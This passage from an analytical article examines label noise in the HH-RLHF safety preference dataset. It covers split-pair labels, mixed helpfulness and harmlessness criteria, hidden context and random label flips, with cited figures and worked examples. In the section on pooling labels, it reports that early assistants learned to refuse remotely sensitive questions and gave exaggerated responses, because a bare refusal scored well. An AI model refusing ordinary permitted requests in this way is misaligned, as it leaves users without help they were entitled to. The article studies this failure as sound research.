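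Training then penalises a classifier for correctly rating both burglary answers as harmful. If it gives each answer a 95 per cent probability of being harmful, its loss is 0.05 on the one labelled "harmful" and 3.00 on the one labelled "harmless", a total of 3.05. If it gives each 50 per cent, the total is only 1.39, the lowest possible for a classifier that gives both answers the same probability.

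Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer can tip the balance. The four types of pair calculated from the filtering results of Kumar and colleagues show by how much. For every 100 pairs in their single-turn HH-RLHF sample, a split would produce these 200 labels:

| Type of pair | Safe, labelled harmless | Safe, labelled harmful | Unsafe, labelled harmless | Unsafe, labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
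| Both safe (85.4) | 85.4 | 85.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both unsafe (4.8) | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Correctly ordered (8.0) | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Inverted (1.8) | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Total | 93.4 | 87.2 | 6.6 | 12.8 |

Of the 100 rejected answers, only 12.8 are unsafe. An unsafe answer gets the label "harmful" in 12.8 of 19.4 cases, or 66 per cent. A safe answer gets it in 87.2 of 180.6 cases, or 48 per cent. Overall, 46.9 per cent of the labels are wrong. Inverted pairs account for only 1.8 percentage points of that, and the rest comes from pairs whose original preference label may have been correct.

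These labels still contain a little information. Unsafe answers get the label "harmful" more than half the time and safe answers less than half the time, as happens whenever correctly ordered pairs outnumber inverted ones. With unlimited data, a classifier could therefore learn to separate the classes. But it would give an ordinary safe answer a 48 per cent probability of being harmful, which would badly mislead anyone who treated that figure as the actual risk.

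The matrix that Zhu and colleagues estimated contains even less information. Their sample differs in having no helpfulness pairs and including long conversations, but their method may also push the estimate towards 50 per cent. It assumes that a text and its two nearest neighbours share a true class, and the only text it rules out as a neighbour is the text itself. After a pair is split, one of a text's neighbours will often be the other half of the pair, which has the opposite label. Under the method's assumptions, neighbours' labels should agree at least half the time, and exactly half the time only if every entry in the matrix is 50 per cent. If the split makes them agree less than half the time, 50 per cent is the closest fit. The accuracy of the two classifiers is better evidence because it does not depend on neighbours.

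### What a perfect safety classifier would score

A classifier that always recognised unsafe answers would also do badly on split labels. It would get one label right in every pair whose answers belong to the same class, both in a correctly ordered pair, and neither in an inverted one. Its accuracy would be

50% + (share of rejected answers that are unsafe − share of chosen answers that are unsafe) / 2.

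For the sample that Kumar and colleagues filtered, this gives 50 + (12.8 − 6.6)/2 = 53.1 per cent. A developer who saw that score would probably discard the classifier, even though it had made no mistakes about safety.

The figure for harmless-base should be higher, because its workers were at least judging harm. Still, Chehbouni and colleagues found 43.7 per cent of its chosen answers harmful. Similarly, in *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a cleaned version of about 2,300 harmless-base pairs leaves out 903, or 39 per cent, as toxic, a category for pairs in which even the chosen answer is harmful. With 43.7 per cent of chosen answers harmful, a perfect safety classifier could score at most 78 per cent, and only if every rejected answer were harmful too. If 47 per cent of rejected answers and 24 per cent of chosen ones are unsafe, the previous section's rough estimate for single-turn pairs,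 it would score 61.5 per cent.

BERT and GPT-2 fell short of even that estimate, so same-class pairs may not be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is the text that both halves of a pair share. Every request appears once under "harmless" and once under "harmful", so a classifier can learn nothing from the request alone. The only useful evidence is in the last answer, which may be a single sentence at the end of a long conversation.

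### The same data kept as pairs

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept the pairs intact. They joined the two conversations into one input and trained Meta's language model Llama 2 to predict which was more harmful. Each pair appeared in both orders, with the label reversed to match, so that the model could not succeed by always picking the same position. It scored 63.74 per cent with the raw labels.

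This comparison changes both the model and whether the pairs are split. Llama 2 is much larger than the other two models, so some of its 14-point advantage over BERT may come from its size. Training BERT on the intact pairs or Llama 2 on the split ones would have been a fairer test. Still, the intact pairs give any model a more sensible task. The burglary label is contradictory when used to classify each answer as harmful or not, but it correctly identifies the worse one.

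The measured noise also depends on what the label is supposed to mean. The cleaning algorithm flagged 15.11 per cent of the labels as errors in the split data and 5.4 per cent in the intact pairs.

The documentation of *Docta* (2023), the software that Zhu and colleagues released with the paper, gives a third figure for the same dataset. It reports annotation errors in 11,959 of 42,537 instances, about 28 per cent, and describes only 484 of them as reversed pairs. It does not explain the count, but the numbers make sense if an instance is a pair and "reversed" means the algorithm changed both labels. It would then have changed one label in each of the other 11,475 pairs, putting both answers in the same class. That makes 12,443 changes among 85,074 labels, or 14.6 per cent, close to the paper's 15.11 per cent. The extra copies of the last answers could explain the small difference.

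| How the label is read | What is counted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Which conversation is more harmful? | Pairs | 5.4% |
| Is this conversation harmful? | Single labels | 15.11% |
| Is this conversation harmful? | Pairs with at least one changed label | 28% |
| Is this conversation harmful? | Pairs with both labels changed | 1.1% |

On this reading, 96 per cent of the pairs that the algorithm flagged after the split looked faulty only because the split had forced their two answers into different classes, not because the answers were in the wrong order.

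Even the 5.4 per cent probably includes labels that are not mistakes. In one flagged pair, the user asks whom to steal money from. One reply recommends earning money instead, and the other says that taking it without permission isn't allowed. The worker found the second reply more harmful and the algorithm flagged the first, but neither reply helps the user steal. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ranking two harmful or two safe conversations can be subjective.

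Another flagged pair is about hiding a licence plate to get free petrol. Zhu and colleagues list it under harmless-base, but Kumar and colleagues attribute what looks like the same pair to PKU-SafeRLHF. Unless both datasets contain it, one of the attributions is wrong. If it comes only from harmless-base, it is not evidence about the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF.

### How much of the gain comes from the test

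After the algorithm had corrected the labels it flagged, Zhu and colleagues trained the models again. The accuracy of all three rose:

| Model and data | Training labels | Test labels of the same kind | Only test items where raw and cleaned labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, split pairs | Raw | 49.72% | 48.01% |
| BERT, split pairs | Cleaned | 68.81% | 63.16% |
| GPT-2, split pairs | Raw | 50.28% | 52.18% |
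| GPT-2, split pairs | Cleaned | 65.82% | 61.46% |
| Llama 2, intact pairs | Raw | 63.74% | 70.16% |
| Llama 2, intact pairs | Cleaned | 70.32% | 72.21% |

The third column exaggerates the benefit because the test labels change along with the training labels. When a model is trained on cleaned labels, it is also tested on labels cleaned by the same algorithm, instead of the raw labels used to test the other models. It can therefore gain accuracy by learning patterns in the algorithm's changes, including its mistakes.

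Zhu and colleagues were aware of this problem and added the test in the last column, which is the same for both versions of each model. On this test, cleaning improves Llama 2 by only 2 points, instead of 6.6. With its training labels unchanged, Llama 2 scores 6.4 points higher on the items where the labels agree than on the raw test. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from an easier test.

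The gains for the split data hold up better, at 15 points for BERT and 9 for GPT-2. This makes sense, since the split had created many contradictory labels and the algorithm removed some of them. However, the agreement test is also biased towards typical examples and models trained on the algorithm's output, because it keeps only items whose labels the algorithm left unchanged. Zhu and colleagues had people check 200 cleaned labels in each of three other datasets, but none in harmless-base, so nobody can tell from these results how often its new labels are right.

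The credibility score has a similar weakness. After cleaning, it rises from 50.0 to 76.7, and the estimated error rates fall to 22.8 per cent for harmless examples and 23.8 per cent for harmful ones. But if half the labels were wrong initially, correcting 15 in every hundred would leave at least 35 wrong. Either the error estimate before cleaning is too high or the one after cleaning is too low. The later estimate is especially suspect. The algorithm changes labels that disagree with those of similar texts, and the estimator then treats such agreement as a sign of accuracy, so cleaning could raise the score even if many of the changes were wrong.

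### Datasets with a label for each answer

The near-random results on harmless-base might suggest that BERT and GPT-2 were too weak to judge safety. The other conversation datasets in the same study make this unlikely. BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University, has a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each answer, and both models did well on its raw labels:

| Dataset | What the original label describes | Credibility | BERT, raw labels | GPT-2, raw labels |
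|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | One answer | 86.6 | 88.44% | 86.15% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Each of two answers separately | 88.4 | 86.04% | 88.44% |
| Anthropic's red-team conversations | One whole conversation | 81.9 | 79.26% | 81.53% |
| Harmless-base, split | A choice between two conversations | 50.0 | 49.72% | 50.28% |

PKU-SafeRLHF is the most useful dataset to compare with harmless-base, because Zhu and colleagues also split its pairs into single answers. The split did no visible damage there, since each answer kept the safety label it already had. Turning a preference between two answers into a separate safety label for each one made the harmless-base labels unreliable.

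The red-team conversations are the closest match in content because they come from the same kind of attack on Anthropic's models. Workers rated the harm in each conversation on a five-level scale, and Zhu and colleagues counted the lowest two levels as harmless. They also split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of its whole conversation, so a harmless question from the assistant could be labelled "harmful". BERT still reached 79 per cent, well above its result on the split pairs.

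The gap between 88 and 50 per cent overstates how much better the labels in BeaverTails are. A classifier can get some of those labels right by recognising a dangerous request, because dangerous requests tend to get more unsafe answers. This shortcut doesn't work on the split pairs. The higher scores therefore partly measure how well the models recognise risky topics.

No one seems to have repeated the split experiment with a current language model. The closest later evidence comes from Chehbouni and colleagues, who trained BERT on the harmless-base answers they had sorted by hand. It scored 81 per cent on harmful answers, 79 per cent on unhelpful ones and 52 per cent on acceptable ones, which were the smallest category. Their task had three classes and far fewer examples than the split experiment, but the result suggests that a small model can recognise harmful answers in this dataset when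 the labels are about harm in a single answer.

A larger model would probably do better than BERT on split labels too, but a higher score would not necessarily mean that it classifies safety more accurately. A classifier that uses only whether an answer is safe cannot beat the accuracy given by the formula above. Any further accuracy must come from other differences between chosen and rejected answers, such as how severe the harm is when both are unsafe.

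### When a classifier only has to rank

Splitting pairs may be reasonable if the aim is a reward model, which only has to put answers in the right order. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) compared classifiers trained on split pairs with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise. They report that the classifiers work well as reward models.

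This does not contradict the result on harmless-base. Suppose a classifier gives the chosen burglary answer a 70 per cent probability of being harmful and the rejected one 90 per cent. With a cut-off at 50 per cent, it classifies both as harmful and gets one of the two split labels wrong. If it did the same on every pair, it would rank every pair correctly but have an accuracy of 50 per cent.

The argument for classifiers is that their error rates limit how many pairs they can put in the wrong order. A classifier can only misorder a pair if it misclassifies at least one of the two answers, so the share of misordered pairs can't exceed the sum of its error rates on chosen and rejected answers. If both rates are 5 per cent, at least 90 per cent of the pairs are in the right order. For BERT on the raw split labels, the two rates add up to about 100 per cent, so its ranking could be anywhere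 from useless to good. Zhu and colleagues could have measured this by counting how often BERT gave the rejected answer a higher probability of harm than the chosen answer in the same pair, but they only report its accuracy on single examples.

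## What happens when helpfulness and harmlessness labels are mixed?

A reward model can learn a ranking from intact pairs, but HH-RLHF combines two rankings, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Workers compared about 73 per cent of the pairs for helpfulness and the rest for harmlessness, so a reward model trained on all of them has to fit both criteria with a single score. The criteria often agree, for instance when one answer is nonsense, but they conflict most over refusals. A worker judging helpfulness will often reject a refusal that a worker judging harmlessness would choose, and each label is correct by its own criterion.

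### How correct labels contradict each other

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives two examples, with a separate score for each criterion:

| Request | Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives an address | 9.63 | −30.25 |
| A senator's home address | Declines | −0.46 | 15.13 |
| How to make a phishing website more effective | Declines and offers legitimate help | 11.81 | 12.31 |
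| How to make a phishing website more effective | Declines and warns that phishing is a crime | −5.06 | 18.50 |

In the address pair, the answer that gives the address is 10 points ahead of the refusal on helpfulness but 45 points behind on harmlessness. Neither phishing answer helps anyone steal data, but their helpfulness and harmlessness labels would still conflict, because the blunter refusal is slightly more harmless but much less helpful.

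Suppose annotators compare a refusal with a compliant answer 1,000 times, for similar requests. In 730 comparisons they judge helpfulness and prefer the refusal 20 per cent of the time. In the other 270 they judge harm and prefer the refusal 90 per cent of the time. The refusal wins 146 + 243 = 389 comparisons, or 38.9 per cent. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two groups fits this rate by scoring compliance 0.45 above refusal. Trained on the harm labels alone, it would score refusal 2.20 above compliance.

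No annotator made a mistake here, so checking the labels would not help, and collecting more in the same proportions would only reproduce the 38.9 per cent. Unlike random flips at a rate below one half, mixed criteria can reverse the order of two answers, depending on the proportions. If helpfulness labels made up less than 57 per cent of these comparisons, the refusal would score higher. The developer's budget for each kind of label would therefore determine which answer scores higher, a safety question that no annotator was asked to decide.

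### Testing a model on the other criterion

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict by training reward models on 11 mixtures, from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10 percentage points. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so differences in the amount of data could not explain the results. They repeated this for seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

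Bai and colleagues report that models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did "significantly worse than chance" on the other criterion, though they plot the accuracies as curves without printing the values. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right half the time. One that scored well below half must have learned to prefer responses that the other group of workers tended to reject, so reversing its scores would have made it more accurate on that criterion.

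Models trained on a mixture did well on both criteria, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. Bai and colleagues also multiplied the loss on harmlessness pairs by a weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent for the smallest model but only 1.5 per cent for the largest. Average accuracy across the two criteria was higher with a weight of 2 or 3 than with 1. This is roughly as expected, because the data for most of their experiments had about 96,000 helpfulness pairs and 44,000 harmlessness pairs, so a weight of 2.2 would give both groups equal influence. In the invented example, any weight above about 2.03 would put the refusal ahead.

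*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives more detailed figures from 54 small reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Each of six language models was trained three times on each version of the data: helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs, or both. Every pair in the tests below has one refusal and one compliant answer, so guessing would be right half the time. XSTest combines dangerous requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words.

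| Test | Better answer | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, dangerous requests | Refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, harmless requests | Compliance | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Do Not Answer | Refusal | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% |

Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels are the only ones that distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones to any useful degree. With the two XSTest rows weighted equally, they average 75 per cent, while the helpfulness models average 51 per cent and the harmlessness models 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that models trained on both criteria frequently do worse than models trained on one. This is true on individual tests, but each single-criterion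 model does well mainly by preferring the same kind of answer everywhere.

### How the prompt reveals the criterion

The mixed models could not have done this if the pooled labels were simply contradictory. Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed model may first identify the kind of data and then score the answer accordingly. The reward model is never given the name of the criterion, but it could use the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of data, because workers wrote very different prompts for the two tasks.

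Chehbouni and colleagues found only one topic common to the helpfulness and harmlessness collections, which was the conversation between worker and assistant itself. The helpfulness topics included cooking, history and holidays. The harmlessness topics included digital piracy and alcohol, and the most distinctive words were slurs and terms for crimes. A word like "oregano" is therefore fairly reliable evidence to a model that the label is about helpfulness.

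Bai and colleagues tested how easily red-teaming prompts can be told apart from helpfulness prompts. They measured how far a prompt's internal representation in a language model lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, the best version of this method rated the red-teaming prompt as more unusual about 85 per cent of the time, without having seen any harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, the largest model reached 94 per cent and the smallest reached 86 per cent.

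To see what this does to the score, let q be the share of helpfulness labels among prompts that look alike to the model. If annotators prefer refusals at the same rates as before, the refusal wins with probability 0.2q + 0.9(1 − q):

| Kind of prompt (invented) | q | Refusal wins | Score of refusal minus compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary request | 0.98 | 21.4% | −1.30 |
| Gives no clue | 0.73 | 38.9% | −0.45 |
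| Equally common in both collections' labels | 0.50 | 55.0% | 0.20 |
| Looks like an attack | 0.05 | 86.5% | 1.86 |

When the prompt gives a clear clue, the mixed model ends up close to the right single-criterion model, and the contradiction almost disappears.

The results of Tanwar and Atanasova fit this account. On their 17 tests of helpfulness, which mostly use ordinary prompts, the mixed models always score within 8 points of the helpfulness models and average about one point lower. Both do badly on one set of tricky instructions, where the worse answer is superficially helpful. The helpfulness models score 23 per cent and the mixed models 21 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the harmlessness models. The mixed models seem to apply what they learned from the helpfulness labels, even where the harmlessness criterion would have worked better.

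Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They first trained reward models on the original HH-RLHF labels and found that the models judged responses to harmful prompts by harm and responses to harmless prompts by helpfulness. To study what happens when the prompt doesn't indicate which criterion applies, they had to relabel half the data.

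### Where the clue misleads

A model that infers the criterion from the prompt relies on how workers happened to divide the subjects between them. This is most obviously a problem for borderline requests. In an example from Tanwar and Atanasova, the harmlessness model treats a request for an email address as a breach of privacy and prefers the refusal, while the helpfulness and mixed models prefer the informative answer. The first section's question about taking another painkiller is similar, since either a worried patient or a red-teamer could have written it.

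Harmful requests in the helpfulness data cause a different problem, though most probably do little damage if red-teamers tried the same subject far more often. But suppose that 5 in 1,000 helpfulness prompts and 3 in 1,000 red-teaming prompts ask about mixing household chemicals. The helpfulness collection is larger, so 82 per cent of these prompts have helpfulness labels. At the same preference rates as before, the refusal wins only 33 per cent of the comparisons, and the model learns to prefer compliance on a subject where mistakes can be fatal. The request for Senator Warren's address in the second section may be a real example, if Kumar and colleagues are right that its label is about helpfulness.

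In the tests in the table above, the mixed models correctly rank the refusal higher for 87 per cent of offensive requests but only 42 per cent of dangerous ones. Wording may explain much of this gap, because slurs are common in the red-teaming data and almost absent from the helpfulness data, while a dangerous request can be phrased like any other practical question. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two sets of requests may differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, pooling protects best against requests that are easy to recognise as attacks.

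The clue can also mislead in the other direction. Some red-teaming prompts were harmless, such as the question about alphabet soup, but their pairs still have harm labels. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in harmlessness prompts than in helpfulness prompts. A model trained on both kinds of label may therefore rate responses to a harmless question containing these words by harm, and favour a refusal.

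### What one score converges to when the criterion is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing criterion hidden context, a term for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is not in the reward model's input. The term also covers differences between annotators and even the day of the week, if that affects their judgement.

In their model, answer a has a utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher utility. The dataset only reveals p(a, b), the share of contexts in which a beats b. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model then ranks the answers by their Borda count, which is also the name of an equivalent voting rule:

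BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all answers b

The count includes a's comparison with itself, which counts as one half. If large scores are not penalized, then at the minimum of the loss, the model must predict as many wins for each answer as it actually had, because otherwise changing the answer's score would reduce the loss. An answer with more wins therefore needs a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score. HH-RLHF meets none of these conditions, so the theorem describes a tendency rather than predicting exact scores. It still shows what is lost when the criterion behind each label is missing.

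Mixed labels do not record how strong each preference is. Suppose annotators always follow the scores for the senator's address, and 73 per cent of them judge helpfulness while the rest judge harmlessness. The address wins 73 per cent of the comparisons, so its learned score is 0.99 above that of the refusal. Averaging the original scores with the same weights ranks the refusal higher, at 3.7 against −1.1 for the address. If the harmlessness score of the address were −3,000 instead of −30, its average would be far lower, but the labels and the reward model would not change.

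Averaging helpfulness and harmlessness only makes sense if the two scales are comparable, and comparing them requires a judgement about how much harm a given amount of help is worth. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data, because people can make the same choices whether they care slightly or enormously.

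Another consequence is that the order of two answers can depend on a third. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example, in which the columns show the utility of each option in different contexts:

| Option | 60% of contexts | 30% of contexts | 10% of contexts | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

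A beats B in 60 per cent of contexts and has more than twice B's average utility. But B gets the highest score because it beats C 90 per cent of the time, while A beats C only 60 per cent of the time. In safety data, a refusal's score could rise or fall relative to a compliant answer's depending on how often each had been compared with gibberish.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking still matches average utility if hidden context shifts each answer's utility independently and according to the same distribution, as simple inattention might. Switching the criterion from helpfulness to harmlessness violates both conditions, because it lowers the utility of many compliant answers and raises that of refusals at the same time.

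### An experiment without the clue

To see how hidden context affects a real reward model, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of HH-RLHF by the opposite criterion. A cooking question could now be labeled for harmlessness and a robbery question for helpfulness, so the criterion could no longer be inferred from the prompt. They trained Llama 2 reward models on these labels and tested them on 187 jailbreak prompts, each paired with one safe answer and one harmful one.

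| Training labels and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and spread, cautious ranking | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten-level distribution, cautious ranking | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pooled model prefers the harmful answer almost seven times as often as the harmlessness model. This shows what pooling can do when the prompt gives no clue to which criterion the label used, but it doesn't measure the damage from pooling the original labels, where the prompt is usually a strong clue. The new GPT-3.5 labels were also imperfect, matching the original workers' labels only 63 per cent of the time on the same criterion. GPT-3.5's instructions for judging harm also listed "inappropriate and unhelpful" answers, so the harm labels partly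 reflected helpfulness. This may explain why the harmlessness model scored at chance on helpfulness, while Bai and colleagues' harmlessness models scored well below chance.

The last two rows use the method that gives the paper its title. The reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range should be wide when people using different criteria would judge the answer differently. Developers can then rank answers by the low end of the range, in this case the level that the score falls below only 1 per cent of the time. Suppose a safe answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a harmful one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The low end is −1.16 for the safe answer and −1.83 for the harmful one, so the safe answer ranks first despite its lower mean.

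The improvement depends on the cautious ranking. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the mean instead, the two new models preferred the harmful answer on 30.5 and 32.1 per cent of prompts, compared with 25.1 per cent for the ordinary pooled model. With the cautious ranking, one new model's rate was 20.3 per cent, only nine prompts fewer than the pooled model. The other's was 13.4 per cent, which is more convincing but still over three times the rate of the model trained only on harm labels.

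### What pooling gains and what it costs

Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness labels remains a reasonable choice for an assistant that has to answer ordinary questions and refuse dangerous ones. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's language models trained with both kinds of feedback were very helpful and significantly more harmless than those trained for helpfulness alone, although workers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpfulness-only models.

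The helpfulness labels can also improve refusals. In the phishing example, harmlessness alone favours the blunt refusal, but a pooled score could favour one that offers legitimate help. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained assistants with their reward models. Early versions of these assistants gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure.

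Their explanation is that "I can't answer that" was enough to earn a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, so the assistant learned to refuse faster than it learned to help. Because each attack continued from the more harmful answer, later turns contained few thoughtful responses. The model could therefore learn from the labels what to avoid, but not what a response much better than a refusal looked like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

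Larger models may pay less for pooling. Tanwar and Atanasova report these accuracies on held-out HH-RLHF pairs of the kind each model was trained on:

| Language model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
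| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

The drop from mixing labels shrinks from about 6 points to 1 as SmolLM2 grows, which agrees with Bai and colleagues' findings. GPT-2 large doesn't fit this pattern, but its mixed version also varied far more between training runs than the others. All six models are tiny by current standards, so the table provides little evidence about the size of the drop in a large modern reward model.

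Tanwar and Atanasova find that even when a mixed model ranks a pair correctly, its scores are closer to zero than those of the single-criterion models. They interpret this as poorer calibration, but a well-calibrated model should produce smaller gaps when the criterion is uncertain, as in the invented example. Bai and colleagues compared score gaps with actual accuracy and found mixed models slightly under-confident, so the uncertainty may not justify all of the shrinkage.

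Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the networks. For each single-criterion model, they selected the 10 per cent of neurons (the network's internal units) that were most active on its own kind of data. The two selections overlapped by about 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models reduced accuracy by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to either criterion reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair because, with a 50 per cent overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either specific group.

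They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-criterion model into the mixed model. On safety tests, the two sources usually pushed the mixed model's accuracy in opposite directions, as one would expect if contradictory labels had been adjusting the same parts of the network. On helpfulness tests, there was no clear pattern.

Developers who use HH-RLHF can avoid most of this because its helpfulness and harmlessness collections are still separate. They can record the criterion with each pair, or train a reward model for each criterion and choose explicitly how to combine the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this only works if annotators used the recorded criterion. A red-teaming worker who marks a useless answer as "more harmful" because it is useless has judged helpfulness, but the pair is still stored in the harmlessness collection.

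## How much random label error can a reward model tolerate?

Unlike mixed criteria, random flips cannot reverse the order in which a reward model ranks two answers, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels and the model has enough data to average over them. In experiments, most reward models still rank answers well above chance when researchers flip 30 per cent of the labels. But the gaps between their scores shrink at much lower flip rates, and a language model trained on flipped labels can get much worse while ranking accuracy hardly changes.

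### How flips change the observed preferences

Suppose annotators prefer the safer of two answers with probability p, and a fault then reverses each label with probability e. The dataset marks the safer answer as chosen if the annotator preferred it and no flip occurred, or if the annotator preferred the other one and a flip did occur:

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

*When Human Preferences Flip* gives this formula in a general form that lets e differ from pair to pair. With a constant e, subtracting one half from both sides gives

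p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

If e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so an answer that most annotators prefer also wins most of the recorded comparisons, but by a smaller margin. For example, if p is 0.9 and e is 0.3, p′ is 0.66. The score gap that fits these probabilities falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66.

| Labels flipped | p′ if p = 0.9 | Score gap if p = 0.9 | Score gap if p = 0.99 | Labels needed for a near-tie, relative to clean data |
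|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 2.11 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

Large score gaps shrink the most, because p′ cannot exceed 1 − e. With clean labels, the score gap for a pair on which 99 per cent of annotators agree is about twice the gap for a pair on which 90 per cent agree. When 30 per cent of labels are flipped, it is only a quarter larger. A safety reward model trained on such labels would still rank a dangerous answer below a safe one, but it would penalise the dangerous answer little more than a mildly objectionable one.

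The last column shows why tolerance runs out abruptly. The number of labels needed to detect a small lead grows with the inverse square of the lead, so going from 30 to 40 per cent flips halves the lead and quadruples the labels needed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 labels in which 33.6 per cent differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, although the fit was slightly looser, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. The noise came from the Bradley-Terry model, so mistakes were most common on pairs with similar rewards.

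The formula also assumes that the model doesn't memorise individual labels. Most answers appear in only one comparison, so flipped labels can average out only across similar pairs. A network large enough to fit every pair separately will learn the flipped labels too.

Randomly flipping labels adds to the errors already in the data. In the HH-RLHF sample that Kumar and colleagues filtered, about 18 per cent of the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer already had inverted labels. Flipping 30 per cent of all labels at random would raise that share to 37 per cent. The model would have to learn the difference between safe and unsafe answers from these pairs, which number fewer than 5,000.

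### What happens when researchers flip the labels

The best-known flipping experiments come from Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They used HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and two general datasets, UltraFeedback and LMSYS, and trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance hardly changed until they had flipped 30 to 40 per cent of the labels. At 30 per cent, the models kept these shares of their best accuracy:

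| Language model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 92.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 84.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 90.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% |

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. Suppose a model's best accuracy on HH-RLHF is 70 per cent, roughly what the small models in the previous section achieved. A model that guessed would keep 71 per cent of that. Keeping 88.6 per cent means an accuracy of 62 per cent, a loss of two fifths of the advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9 per cent, as Llama 2 did, means an accuracy of 55 per cent and a loss of about three quarters. The chat version did much better on HH-RLHF, but its developers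 had already trained it on part of that dataset, so it had seen some of the correct labels.

Shen and colleagues also found that models became less confident as the flip rate rose, with the probability given to the better answer moving towards 0.5, as the formula predicts. This happened faster for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other datasets, which they take as a sign that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. The arithmetic supports this. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong at random, flipping a random 30 per cent of all labels produces a total error rate of 40 per cent. But HH-RLHF also contains more pairs of similar answers than UltraFeedback, and this may also explain the faster drop, because a model trained on close pairs starts with smaller gaps between its scores.

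The lower confidence reduced the calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30 per cent of the labels were flipped. This doesn't make the noisy model more useful, because a model that gave every answer a 50 per cent chance of winning would have a calibration error of zero without being able to tell which answer was better.

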